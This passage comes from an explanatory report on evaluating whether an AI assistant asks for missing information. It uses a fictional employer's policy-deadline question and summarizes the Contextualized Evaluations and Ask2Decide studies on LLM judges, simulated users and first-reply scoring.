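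Judging is also easier if the judge answers several narrow questions instead of deciding whether a reply "abstains". Two such questions would be enough to separate most replies to the Tier 2 question when it is asked without the policy.

| Reply | Does it give a deadline? | Does it say the policy is missing? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Deadlines vary between companies, but you usually have thirty days." | Yes | No | Generic answer with a hedge |
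| "I can't see Halden's policy. If it follows common practice, you have thirty days." | Yes | Yes | Conditional answer |
| "I can't see Halden's policy. Could you paste the Tier 2 section?" | No | Yes | Request for the right document |
| "Could you give me more context?" | No | No | Vague question |

Halden can then decide how many points each label is worth without marking all the replies again. Before trusting the judge, the team should label about a hundred replies by hand, including many hedged ones.

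### Showing the judge the user's situation

A judge also has to know what the user needed. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, collected 1,881 queries that left out something about the user or the purpose, such as "Is coffee good for you?" For each query, they wrote follow-up questions and answers that supplied context, such as the user having high blood pressure. Judges then compared pairs of responses with and without this context.

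The table shows how often GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash won. The rest were ties.

| Who saw the context | Model judges: GPT-4o / Gemini | Human judges: GPT-4o / Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 39.1% / 53.0% | 40.2% / 48.8% |
| The judges only | 53.7% / 46.0% | 40.9% / 50.5% |
| The judges and the responding models | 68.1% / 31.8% | 52.8% / 33.0% |

In the middle row, the responding models still had only the original query, but showing the context to the model judges changed which model won. The human judges preferred Gemini until the responding models had the context too, so model judges may react more strongly to added context than people do. Context also made the model judges agree with one another more and made both kinds of judge less likely to choose based on style.

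At Halden, the judge should see the policy along with a line describing the user's situation, such as "the employee will file on day twenty if she believes she has thirty days." Halden can take these situations from its own tickets, although Malaviya and colleagues had to imagine theirs.

### Simulated users and the first reply

Once an assistant asks a question, the test needs a simulated user to answer it. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how simulated users differ from people. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling rides for a small fleet. The agent gets a request and incomplete records. An "operator" knows facts that the records lack, for example that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 today.

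Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without giving the fact that would fix it. An ordinary simulated operator did this in 7% of its replies. Tang and colleagues then built a simulator that copied the rates in the human sessions, and it left out the fact 48% of the time.

The participants had the missing facts written in front of them, whereas an employee may never have seen the policy. A simulated Halden employee therefore needs to be even less helpful than the participants were. The team can count how often people in real conversations paste the right page, paste the wrong one, or answer from memory, and set the simulator to match those rates.

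Ask2Decide scores plans against the true facts, including the ones the agent never learned. A plan that can't work gets a loss of 1. For any other plan, the loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best possible plan, up to 1. If the shortest set of routes is 100 kilometers, a workable plan of 110 kilometers has a loss of 0.1. Useful questions lead to better plans, so no judge has to decide whether the agent's questions were sensible.

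The benchmark also tests whether agents ask about the right things. It pairs many of the facts that affect the best plan with a "twin", a similar fact that does not. For example, the return time of vehicle 1 changes the best plan, but an equally strict return time for vehicle 2 doesn't. The operator answers only specific questions, so an agent learns nothing by asking "Any other constraints?"

Tang and colleagues tested four models, one of which asked almost no questions. Before making their first plan, the other three learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins, so their questioning was only slightly better than indiscriminate. On one group of large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task and still learned only 37% of the facts that mattered. A Halden test could use the deadline for Tier 3 exceptions as a twin, to distinguish an assistant that has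 worked out that it needs the Tier 2 section from one that asks for every tier's deadline.

When the four models had to ask for the missing facts, their first plans were unworkable in 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts from the start. Most of these failures therefore came from facts the models hadn't found out.

Final plans were much better than first plans, but partly because the agent can infer from a rejection that something is wrong. GLM-5.3 Flash asked fewer than one question per task, yet its average loss fell from 0.98 on the first plan to 0.62 after up to two revisions. Tang and colleagues therefore judge an agent's questions by its first plan and treat the final plan as a measure of recovery. Halden should also score the first reply separately, because an employee who reads "thirty days" has no reason to object.
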